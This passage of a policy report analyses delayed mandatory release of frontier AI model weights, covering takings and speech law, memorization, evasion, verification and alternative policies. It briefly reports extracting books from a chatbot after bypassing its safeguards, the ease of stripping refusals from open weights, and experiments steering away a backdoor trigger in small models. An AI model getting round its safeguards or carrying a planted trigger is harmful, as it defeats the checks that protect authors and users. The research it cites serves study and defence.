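The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court applied this requirement to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

Before selling a pesticide in the United States, a company must register it and give the government studies of its safety. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such studies. Under 1978 amendments, a company that submitted data on a new active ingredient got ten years of exclusive use. After that, a competitor could rely on the data to register its own product, but it had to offer to pay if fewer than 15 years had passed since the original submission. An arbitrator set the price if the two companies couldn't agree. The amendments also let the government disclose most safety data to the public.

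The Court held that a trade secret is property and that disclosure destroys it, because its value lies in keeping others out. Courts weigh the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and whether it upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably invested. The third factor decided Monsanto's case, and the outcome depended on when the company had submitted its data.

| Date of submission | What the law promised at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? | Rough equivalent for AI |
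|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing about secrecy | No | Weights given to an agency with no promise of secrecy |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | Yes | Models that a developer shared under a promise of secrecy |
| From October 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use, then paid use by competitors | No | Models licensed after a release law takes effect |

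The 2026 executive order calls for confidentiality and intellectual property protection when developers share models with the government, so those models would probably belong in the middle row. Models that a company trained before Congress passed a release law, and never shared, fit that row less exactly. But their owners also invested in the reasonable belief that they could keep the weights secret, and could make a good claim for payment.

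For the last group of data, Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell. Both the advance notice and the permission were essential. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists. The companies had plenty of notice, but the lead opinion found that the state offered them nothing comparable in return. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected the government's claim to part of raisin growers' crops. It said that selling raisins is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property, and distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides.

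AI developers don't currently need a license to sell a model in the United States, so a release law couldn't attach its conditions to one, as it could with pesticide registration. Congress could create a license for frontier models that states the exclusive period, and apply the release requirement only to models licensed afterward. A government lawyer could then argue that models able to find thousands of software flaws are more like pesticides than raisins. The developer's lawyer would reply that the government can't sensibly license a product because it is dangerous and then order the developer to give it to everyone. To answer that objection, the government would need evidence that a year of preparation had made the model safer to publish.

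Monsanto's case is also an imperfect precedent because competitors could rely on Monsanto's studies without necessarily seeing them. The law also generally barred officials from disclosing the studies to foreign or multinational pesticide companies, whereas a government can't limit published weights to Americans.

If a developer won, the government might owe a lot of money. If a twelve-month rule puts 12% of a model's revenue at risk, $1.2 billion would be at risk for a model that earns $10 billion over its life. That figure doesn't subtract the cost of running the model or add the value of any methods that the weights reveal. A cheaper arrangement, based on the pesticide law, would have cloud companies that host the model pay its developer a fee for roughly the first six months after release. The fee would be easy to collect from a few large hosts, but not from people who run the model on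 their own machines.

### Would publication be compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Courts in the 1990s treated some encryption source code as protected speech, but weights are billions of numbers that no one reads, and no court has settled whether they are protected too. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel and colleagues, published version) cites scholars on both sides of that question. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

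Arguing that weights are speech helps advocates of openness by making publication harder to ban, but it also gives developers grounds to object to a law that forces them to publish. The government's best reply is that it wants people to have a working tool and doesn't care what message, if any, the developer expresses through it. This argument is fairly strong for a law that covers only weights, but weaker for one that also makes the developer write an account of the model's dangers.

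### Other people's words in the weights

A developer may not have the right to publish everything in its own model. Models can memorize passages of their training data word for word, so publishing the weights may mean distributing other people's books and private details.

Cooper and colleagues tested this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave open models short passages from books and calculated the probability that each model would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would do so more than half the time. To have a 50% chance of reproducing 50 tokens, a model must give each correct token an average probability of about 98.6%, so luck can't explain the result. Memorization varied greatly, and the model had retained almost nothing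 of some less famous novels.

Closed models memorize books too. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce nearly 96% of the same Harry Potter book after bypassing its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 77% and Grok 3, which Musk promised to publish, about 70%, both without a jailbreak. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after 4%, so its result doesn't show that it had memorized less. People can remove such refusals once they have the weights.

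Courts disagree about whether a model that has memorized a work contains a copy of it. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics they could reproduce. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it didn't store the pictures used to train it. In the United States, a judge found in June 2025 that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, and noted that filters kept copies from reaching Claude's users. Publishing a model's weights would remove such filters, so a ruling that a company may train on a book doesn't settle whether it may publish the resulting weights.

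Personal data raises a similar problem. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 memorized passages, some with real people's contact details. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. Europeans can ask a company to erase their data in many circumstances. The developer of a closed model can block outputs containing the data and leave it out of the next version, but after publication it can't do either for the copies that other people hold.

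Developers can't reliably remove material from a finished model, because further training can bring back what the model has supposedly unlearned. They can do more before training, by deleting duplicates, removing personal details and buying licenses that cover publication. A release law should require these steps from the start. Otherwise a company that wanted to avoid release could train on material it had no right to publish, then cite the authors' rights as its reason for withholding the weights.

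Congress could instead protect developers from copyright claims over weights that the law made them publish. Authors would then bear the loss and might have a takings claim of their own, unless the law also paid them.

Developers will also want to know who is liable when someone uses a published model to do harm. Nobel and colleagues note that companies releasing weights "as is" already have good defenses, since they no longer control what users do. A company compelled by law to publish would have a stronger defense, and victims might have no one from whom they could realistically recover damages.

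### Ways around the rule

A developer could avoid publication most completely by never launching its best model. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, for safety reasons. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

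If the exclusive period starts at public launch, a developer never has to release a model it keeps internal. It could use that model to do research, write software and train a smaller model for sale. Twelve months after launching the smaller model, it would publish those weights and comply with the law while keeping the stronger model secret. The developer would give up the revenue from selling its best model, but the law would give it an added reason to do so. The public could neither rent the stronger model nor expect its eventual release.

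A milder way to avoid the law is to postpone the official launch. GPT-5.6's limited preview lasted less than two weeks, but a company could call a service a preview for a year while its largest customers used it. A law can prevent this fairly easily by counting the delay from the first time anyone outside the company uses the model, whether or not they pay.

The company could also publish a weaker model than the one it sold. It might release an early version, leave out the last stage of training, or compress the weights until the model made more mistakes. Few users could prove this, because the company might have stopped selling the original by then.

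A developer can avoid any law with a size threshold by splitting a product into several models. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 training operations. A developer uses 7 × 10^25 to train a shared base model, then 2 × 10^25 to train each of three specialists, for programming, science and office work. Counting the base model, each specialist took 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. Customers see one product that sends each question to the right specialist, but training the whole product took 1.3 × 10^26 operations, which is above it. The law could count all the training behind a product, but regulators would then have to decide what belongs to the product, including whether to count search tools and models from other companies.

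### When should the clock start?

Starting the exclusive period at the end of training removes the reward for secrecy. The table shows how many months after training a developer would have to publish under three rules.

| Rule | Launch 3 months after training | Launch 9 months after training | No launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months from launch | 15 | 21 | never |
| 12 months from the end of training | 12 | 12 | 12 |
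| The earlier of 12 months from launch and 18 from the end of training | 15 | 18 | 18 |

The main drawback of the third rule is that it covers models a company has held back because they are dangerous. The staff in Axios' report believe that some of their strongest models can't be released safely even as a monitored service, and publishing the weights would be worse. Every unreleased model would need a safety review before its release date, and the regulator would need the power to put a release on hold.

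The clock that best prevents evasion also has the weakest constitutional case. Monsanto accepted disclosure in exchange for permission to sell, but a company that never sells its model hasn't asked for permission. Congress would have to license large training runs themselves, a much bigger step than licensing sales and one the executive order avoids.

The first day staff use the model for ordinary work is a better marker than the end of training, because the company starts to benefit then and the end of training is open to dispute.

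The regulator would then have to find models that nobody outside the developer has seen. A frontier training run occupies a huge number of chips for weeks or months, which leaves traces in electricity use and cloud bills. Shavit proposed a more direct method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they were training, and the developer would keep a log of the run. Inspectors could then repeat parts of the logged training and check whether they got the same fingerprints. This would require changes to chips or their software, and inspectors would need access to some of a company's most valuable secrets. Employees are an easier source of information, and Nobel and colleagues suggest stronger protection for whistleblowers.

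### Checking the published file

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and if the hashing method is sound, nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. The developer would register the hash of each version on the day it went on sale. When the weights were released a year later, anyone could recalculate the hash and check whether it matched the registered one.

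Registering a hash of the weights costs almost nothing and reveals nothing useful about the model. But a matching hash proves only that the developer published the file it registered. The developer could have registered a weak model and sold access to a strong one. It may also have honest reasons to run several compressed versions at once, and each would need its own hash.

The regulator therefore has to compare the published model with the service. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a suitable test, which involves sending the same prompts to two systems many times and checking whether the answers could plausibly come from the same model. They tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models and found that 11 gave measurably different answers from the weights Meta had published.

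Ordinary ability tests can also catch a weakened copy. Suppose the model on sale completes 80% of some set of tasks and the published one 75%. A regulator that accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the difference needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

tasks for each model. For a drop from 80% to 70%, about 290 are enough. Either number is affordable, although long tasks cost more to run.

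The regulator has to collect the service's answers while the service is still on sale, keep the prompts secret, and use ordinary customer accounts. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, and a developer could likewise send a known inspector's questions to the weaker model. Filters and search tools also change a service's answers, so inspectors would need a way to query the model without them. An honest company might fail an imperfect comparison, so a failed test should lead to an inspection before a fine.

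### Who should hold the weights before release?

A developer could still refuse to publish the weights, go bankrupt or lose them. Depositing a copy with a trusted body at launch would solve this, because the body could publish it on the due date without the developer's help. Businesses already make similar arrangements for software they depend on, in case the supplier fails.

The obvious danger of a central deposit is theft. It would hold every leading developer's recent models before their release dates, and in some cases during a safety hold, so a single break-in could do more damage than a theft from any one company. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, describes 38 ways to steal a model. Governments have lost central stores of sensitive data before. In 2015 the US government's personnel office revealed that hackers had taken background-check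 records on 21.5 million people.

Splitting an encryption key reduces this risk. The developer encrypts the weights with a secret key *s* and deposits only the scrambled file. It then picks random numbers *a* and *b* and draws the curve

f(x) = s + ax + bx².

Five institutions each receive one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve, and therefore the key *s*, while two points are consistent with every possible key. Real systems use a form of arithmetic that makes this exact. A thief would need the file and three of the five points. Release could still happen if two institutions lost their points or refused to provide them.

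The deposit body can't tell whether an encrypted file holds the right model. Inspectors would have to test the model, check its hash and then watch the developer encrypt it inside the company's data center. A government might also pressure three of the institutions to hand over their shares early. Placing some of them abroad would make that harder, but few governments would allow it for a model with military uses.

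A compulsory deposit could itself be a taking. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the US government couldn't demand free copies of a small publisher's books for the Library of Congress, because the publisher got nothing in return. A deposit would be safer in court if it were a condition of the license to sell.

### One country acting alone

A company could try to avoid the rule by moving its headquarters or training runs to another country. Legislators can prevent this by covering every model sold to residents of their own country, wherever the developer trained it. The company could then avoid the rule only by leaving that market. The Supreme Court made the same point about Monsanto, which could sell a pesticide only abroad if it valued its secrets more than American sales.

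This works better in larger markets, since few developers would give up the United States but many might give up a country of ten million people. But in 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next models that handle images as well as text from the EU, despite the size of that market, citing unpredictable regulation. Tech Policy Press argues that the United States should make compliance with safety rules a condition of market access for all models, foreign and domestic, and that this would give it leverage over China. A release rule would require much more of foreign companies than safety rules do, so they could more easily justify staying away.

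Trade agreements may also conflict with a release law. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, in force since 2020, bars each country from demanding the source code of software from the other two as a condition of sale. Weights may not count as source code, but a release law would also cover the code that people need to run them.

Even a law that everyone obeyed would affect countries unevenly, because weights published in one country are available everywhere. If the United States acted alone, American companies would give year-old models to competitors and intelligence services around the world and get nothing in return from closed developers elsewhere. The loss is small while Chinese open models stay only months behind, but it would grow if Chinese companies stopped publishing them. The EU would be in nearly the opposite position, since its law would mostly force American companies to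 release their models, and the US government might well retaliate.

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers and remove much of this imbalance. Each government could easily check whether the other's companies had published the models they sold. Checking whether those companies were keeping better models private would require inspecting their data centers, so each government would have to let the other's inspectors into data centers in its own country.

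## Would another policy serve the same aims better?

No alternative is clearly better than delayed release on all three criteria: how widely it spreads power, how much misuse it adds and how easily a government can enforce it. But several would give outsiders things that old weights don't provide, such as access to the newest models or the hardware to run them, and most of those policies would add less misuse. Publishing every model's weights on launch day would spread power more widely than delayed release, but with a much greater risk of misuse.

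### Publishing every model on launch day

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, replied the same day by proposing a different law. A company would have to publish a model's weights on the day it first offers the model to the public. Internal and research models would be exempt, but governments could still get access to them.

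Gold expects the leading laboratories to capture any other kind of regulation. They would help write the rules, because nobody else understands the technical details well enough. Each incident would then add rules that only large companies could afford to follow. His delayed-release law needs no evaluators, compute thresholds or antitrust waivers, so, he says, there is "nothing in it to game or dodge".

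Gold's worry about capture gained some support in October, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than another bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. But *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised changes after safety advocates objected. Outsiders evidently understood the draft well enough to find its faults, so capture isn't inevitable. Still, Gold's worry applies to delayed release, since companies would lobby over the length of the delay and the grounds for a safety hold.

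Gold says his law would slow frontier AI development but doesn't explain how. It would most likely do so by reducing developers' revenue. Once the newest model's weights are public, competing hosts will push its price down to the cost of running it, and investors will have much less reason to pay for expensive training.

Public launches would probably slow down under Gold's law. Truth on the Market argues that customers will keep paying for a valuable frontier, but the law would leave no closed public model for them to pay for. Moonshot trains strong models and publishes them within days, but it has had closed models to learn from and has used far less computing power than the leaders.

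Companies might still make progress internally. A developer could keep its best model for its own use, or sell it by private contract to a few large customers and argue that it had never offered the model to the public. The public could then end up with weaker models than it has now, while the companies and the governments with access moved further ahead.

The most serious objection is misuse, because criminals would get every public model on its first day and defenders would have no guaranteed head start. A successful slowdown would give defenders more time between models, but none between a model's launch and the release of its weights. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic warns that attackers could make a pandemic virus quickly, while defenses would take years even in the best case. Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it competes with open models, but defenses against such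 a virus would still take longer to develop than the virus itself.

The same statement opposes a ban on open models and calls for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. If Congress added such tests to Gold's law, a model too dangerous to publish couldn't be sold to the public, even as a monitored service. The public would lose a useful product that closed access might have made safe enough.

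Gold's law would be easier to enforce than a delayed-release rule. Anyone could see on launch day whether the weights had been released, and inspectors could compare them with the service while it was still on sale.

### Small "analog" models

The October 2025 proposal by Upadhyay and colleagues is mainly meant to help safety researchers. One to three months after launching a frontier model, the developer would publish a much smaller model trained on the same data and then distilled from the large one, along with documentation of how it was trained. Publication would be voluntary for the first year.

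For a model with three trillion parameters, about the size of Kimi K3, the limits of 0.5% and 5% allow an analog with 15 billion to 150 billion parameters. The published cost estimate of about $93,000 is for an analog with eight billion, which would be too small to qualify. If cost rose in proportion to size, the largest permitted analog would cost about $1.7 million, still very little for a frontier developer.

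The proposal depends on safety methods working on both models. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers studied a model of 0.5 billion parameters with a backdoor, a planted trigger that made it misbehave. They found a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity, that almost eliminated the misbehavior. They then translated the vector for models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%. In another experiment, researchers moved seven steering vectors from models of 1 or 3 billion parameters into one of 8 billion, where they worked about as well as vectors made for that model.

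In both experiments, the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller one, whereas under the proposal it would be 20 to 200 times the size. There is evidence that models even further apart in size represent words in similar ways, but that doesn't show that a safety method would transfer between them. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behavior may appear only in frontier models and that this research is at an early stage. Analogs are therefore promising for developing tools to inspect large models, but finding no problems in an analog wouldn't show that the original was safe.

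Analogs would give researchers information about a current model within three months, instead of after a year. Researchers might find, for instance, that the training data favored the developer's own products. But the developer makes the analog separately, so it could leave out a secret loyalty it had planted in the original.

Customers would gain little power from such a weak model. Upadhyay and colleagues say that Meta reported no measurable loss of API revenue from publishing its Llama models. This is weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, since Meta earns most of its money from advertising.

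The risk of misuse depends on the size of the analog. An analog with 150 billion parameters would be larger than gpt-oss-120b, which was the most capable open model in biology in 2025, according to tests by OpenAI, its developer. The proposal requires a security evaluation before release, and a law should limit the analog's dangerous abilities as well as its size.

### Supervised access

Outsiders can also study and adapt a closed model without holding its weights. Thinking Machines sells a service, Tinker, that lets customers fine-tune models on its servers with their own data and training methods. The company says that hosted fine-tuning provides most of the benefits of openness and still lets the host monitor use and revoke access. It also recommends letting vetted safety researchers examine a model's internals. It points out that researchers discovered how easily users can remove a model's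 refusals only because they could study open weights directly.

In 2024 NTIA recommended that the US government enable independent researchers to study certain closed models, including how they affect the information people receive and how people behave. This would help with control of information because researchers could look for bias while a model was still influencing people, whereas weights released after a delay would arrive too late. The developer shouldn't choose the researchers, because it could exclude its critics.

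Competitors and customers need fair access to a developer's newest model, which delayed release doesn't provide. *AI Neutrality* (2026) proposes that developers treat similar users alike in price, speed and quality of service, and apply the same rule to their own products. It cites Anthropic's crackdown in January 2026 on competitors and outside software tools that used Claude without authorization. If a developer gives its own programming app faster service than a start-up's app, an old open model won't help the start-up much, but a neutrality rule might, because it covers the newest model.

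Supervised access adds little misuse risk as long as the developer can still block dangerous users. Enforcement is harder, because a developer could restrict a competitor's access and call it a safety measure, and a regulator would have to decide whether that was true.

The bigger weakness of supervised access is that it can be withdrawn, as happened with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the export order barred even cyber defenders in partner countries, and that the government lifted it less than three weeks later. The order would not have affected a hospital running published weights on its own servers. Supervised access lets more people use the newest models, but the developer and its government keep control of them.

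### Licensing the weights to vetted organizations

A stronger law could make the developer license its current weights to approved cloud companies, universities and public agencies. Governments have forced companies to license patents, and an arbitrator could set the fee if the two sides disagreed.

Licensing would make customers less dependent on a single supplier for the newest model, which releasing old weights can't do. If three cloud companies could host the model, a customer unhappy with one could move to another. But most of the power would go to organizations that already have a lot of chips and to the officials who approve licensees.

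Every licensee would also be another place from which someone could steal the file. Suppose each has a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* licensees, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 10% for ten licensees and 39% for fifty. A single leak has much the same effect as publication, except that criminals might have the weights before the public knew about it. The government would therefore have to keep the list short and inspect every site, which makes licensing one of the hardest policies to enforce.

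Hedlin suggests a milder arrangement in which the leading closed laboratories sell distillation rights to American open-weight developers. The buyers could legally train their models on the closed models' answers, and the original weights would never leave the seller. Some dangerous abilities might carry over, so the open models would need their own tests. Few laboratories may be willing to sell, since the Manhattan Institute says that fear of distillation is one reason the leading laboratories don't publish even their older models.

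### Public models and computing

Published weights don't help people who can't run them. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, call weights alone "inert" and argue that governments should pay for running and adapting models as well as training them. In the United States, the National Deep Inference Fabric already lets researchers study large open models without their own hardware. Sweden trained its own model, GPT-SW3, because ChatGPT performed poorly in Swedish and other Nordic languages.

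Public computing would reduce the concentration of chips, which a release law doesn't address. It would also make old weights more useful, since a small university could run them without renting chips from the companies that dominate cloud computing.

Governments could also pay for new open models. Hedlin proposes an advance market commitment, in which the US government sets performance and safety standards and promises a fixed payment to any American developer whose open model meets them. The government would pay only on delivery and wouldn't take shares in the company. Hedlin thinks the program would need tens of billions of dollars. He also wants federal agencies that benefit from running their own models to favor open ones. In its open letter, Microsoft asks for public investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods, which would help smaller developers train models of their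 own.

Critics say public technology projects are slow and vulnerable to capture. Tan and colleagues reply that governments also produced GPS and the internet, and that well-designed institutions such as CERN resist capture. Those projects had years to succeed, but a frontier model can lose half its market share in twelve weeks. A public body is therefore probably better suited to hosting other developers' open models than to competing with the leading laboratories. Nonprofit developers have also struggled to attract users. In May 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had about six million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 29,000 for the nonprofit model OLMo 2-7B.

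A public option could also concentrate power in the state. If most citizens used a model that the government ran, officials could see what people asked and influence what they read, so an independent body would have to run it. The added misuse would depend on whether that body published new weights or only hosted models. A public option wouldn't require compelling any company to act, and the main obstacle is its cost.

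### A safe harbor in return for open weights

A government could also offer developers legal protection in exchange for publishing their weights. The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute's October 2026 proposal would grant this protection only to laboratories that commit to scheduled, independently tested open-weight releases. The protection would cover antitrust claims, but not claims over what people did with a company's weights.

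The trade could produce newer open models than a twelve-month rule would, depending on the schedule. It would also avoid most of the constitutional problems with compulsion, because a company could decline. But the company furthest ahead has the most to lose by publishing, so it is the most likely to decline. A company that accepted could also release a weaker version of its flagship model, unless the agreement specified how capable the open model had to be.

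People disagree about whether the laboratories need antitrust protection. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on security. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the laboratories' request a ruse. If Hanley and Rao are right, trading the protection for open weights would let dominant companies coordinate more closely, which could concentrate power in a different way. And if Congress granted the protection without conditions, it could no longer offer it in exchange for open weights.

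Legislators could instead protect developers from liability for misuse. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that developers shouldn't need federal permission to publish weights and shouldn't remain indefinitely liable for what strangers build with them. Liability protection would help a start-up that wants to publish but can't afford lawsuits. It wouldn't persuade a company that earns its money from exclusivity, and it would lead to more misuse than the Manhattan Institute's trade because no one would have to test the models first.

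### Keeping the most dangerous models closed

Some models may never be safe to publish, such as one that could guide an untrained person through making a pandemic virus. Inspectors can watch a handful of companies every day, but not everyone who downloads a file. The government could therefore forbid publishing such models and put checks on their owners instead.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like an employee's. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this in September and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei now wants legislation that also requires risk assessments, testing and audits, and that limits how fast AI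 systems can improve themselves. The Decoder reports that he has also called for a government agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

States may act first. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months.

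These checks could cover models that a company never launches. Evaluators inside the company could see such a model, and a limit on self-improvement could stop one developer from using automated research to gain a large lead. Publishing old weights does almost nothing to reduce the risks from unlaunched models or from such a lead.

Safety evaluations don't limit the power of a model's owner. Testing a model for biological risks won't lower its price or stop a president from using it against opponents. To limit that power, the law would also have to let evaluators see who instructs the most capable systems, look for secret loyalties in those systems, and report to legislators and courts as well as the executive branch.

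It also matters who appoints the evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race while preparing to sell shares to the public. Government appointees would be more independent of the company, but they could give officials more control over it. Amodei's comparison with banking is only partly reassuring, because government examiners worked inside large American banks before the 2008 financial crisis and several of those banks still needed rescuing.

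The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* disputes the argument that models should stay closed because they could help people build weapons. It says that a lack of expertise, laboratories and materials limits attackers more than a lack of written information. It also says that closed models can provide much of the same information and that foreign open models will remain available. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models supports the first point, but newer models give better practical advice. The developer of a closed model can also block users, and the availability of foreign models is a reason to release only models that are no more dangerous than those. These arguments support a high threshold for keeping a model closed permanently, but they don't show that every model will fall below it.

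Neither keeping model weights closed nor releasing them helps with a model that an authoritarian government trains in secret for its own forces. Anthropic says such models may be the most dangerous kind.

### Which policies could a government combine?

| Policy | Power spread | Misuse added | Ease of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Control of older models | Low if open models have caught up, otherwise possibly high | Moderate |
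| Launch-day release | Control of every model offered to the public | Highest | Easy, except for private sales |
| Analog models | Knowledge of current models, but little control | Low, but rises with size | Fairly easy |
| Supervised access and neutrality | Use of current models, without control | Low | Moderate |
| Licensing to vetted organizations | Control of current models, for a few | Moderate, because of leaks | Hard |
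| Public models and computing | Hardware, and possibly new open models | Depends on what the government publishes | Easy, but expensive |
| Antitrust safe harbor | Control of some models, if developers accept | Low to moderate | Fairly easy |
| Permanent closure with checks on owners | None directly, but limits owners' use of their power | Lowest | Hard |

Analog models and supervised access would complement delayed release by helping outsiders during the exclusive period. Public computing would help afterward, when people need somewhere to run the weights. Embedded evaluators could assess internal models throughout, and the few models that defenders can't prepare for could be exempted and kept closed permanently. If such a model were also important to the economy, licensing it to two or three secure hosts would at least give customers a choice of supplier.

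A law can't apply both launch-day release and delayed release to the same model, but it could use launch-day release for models that pass every danger test. A company also can't trade its weights for the safe harbor if it already has to publish them. Congress could offer the safe harbor first and apply the mandate only to companies that refused the trade.
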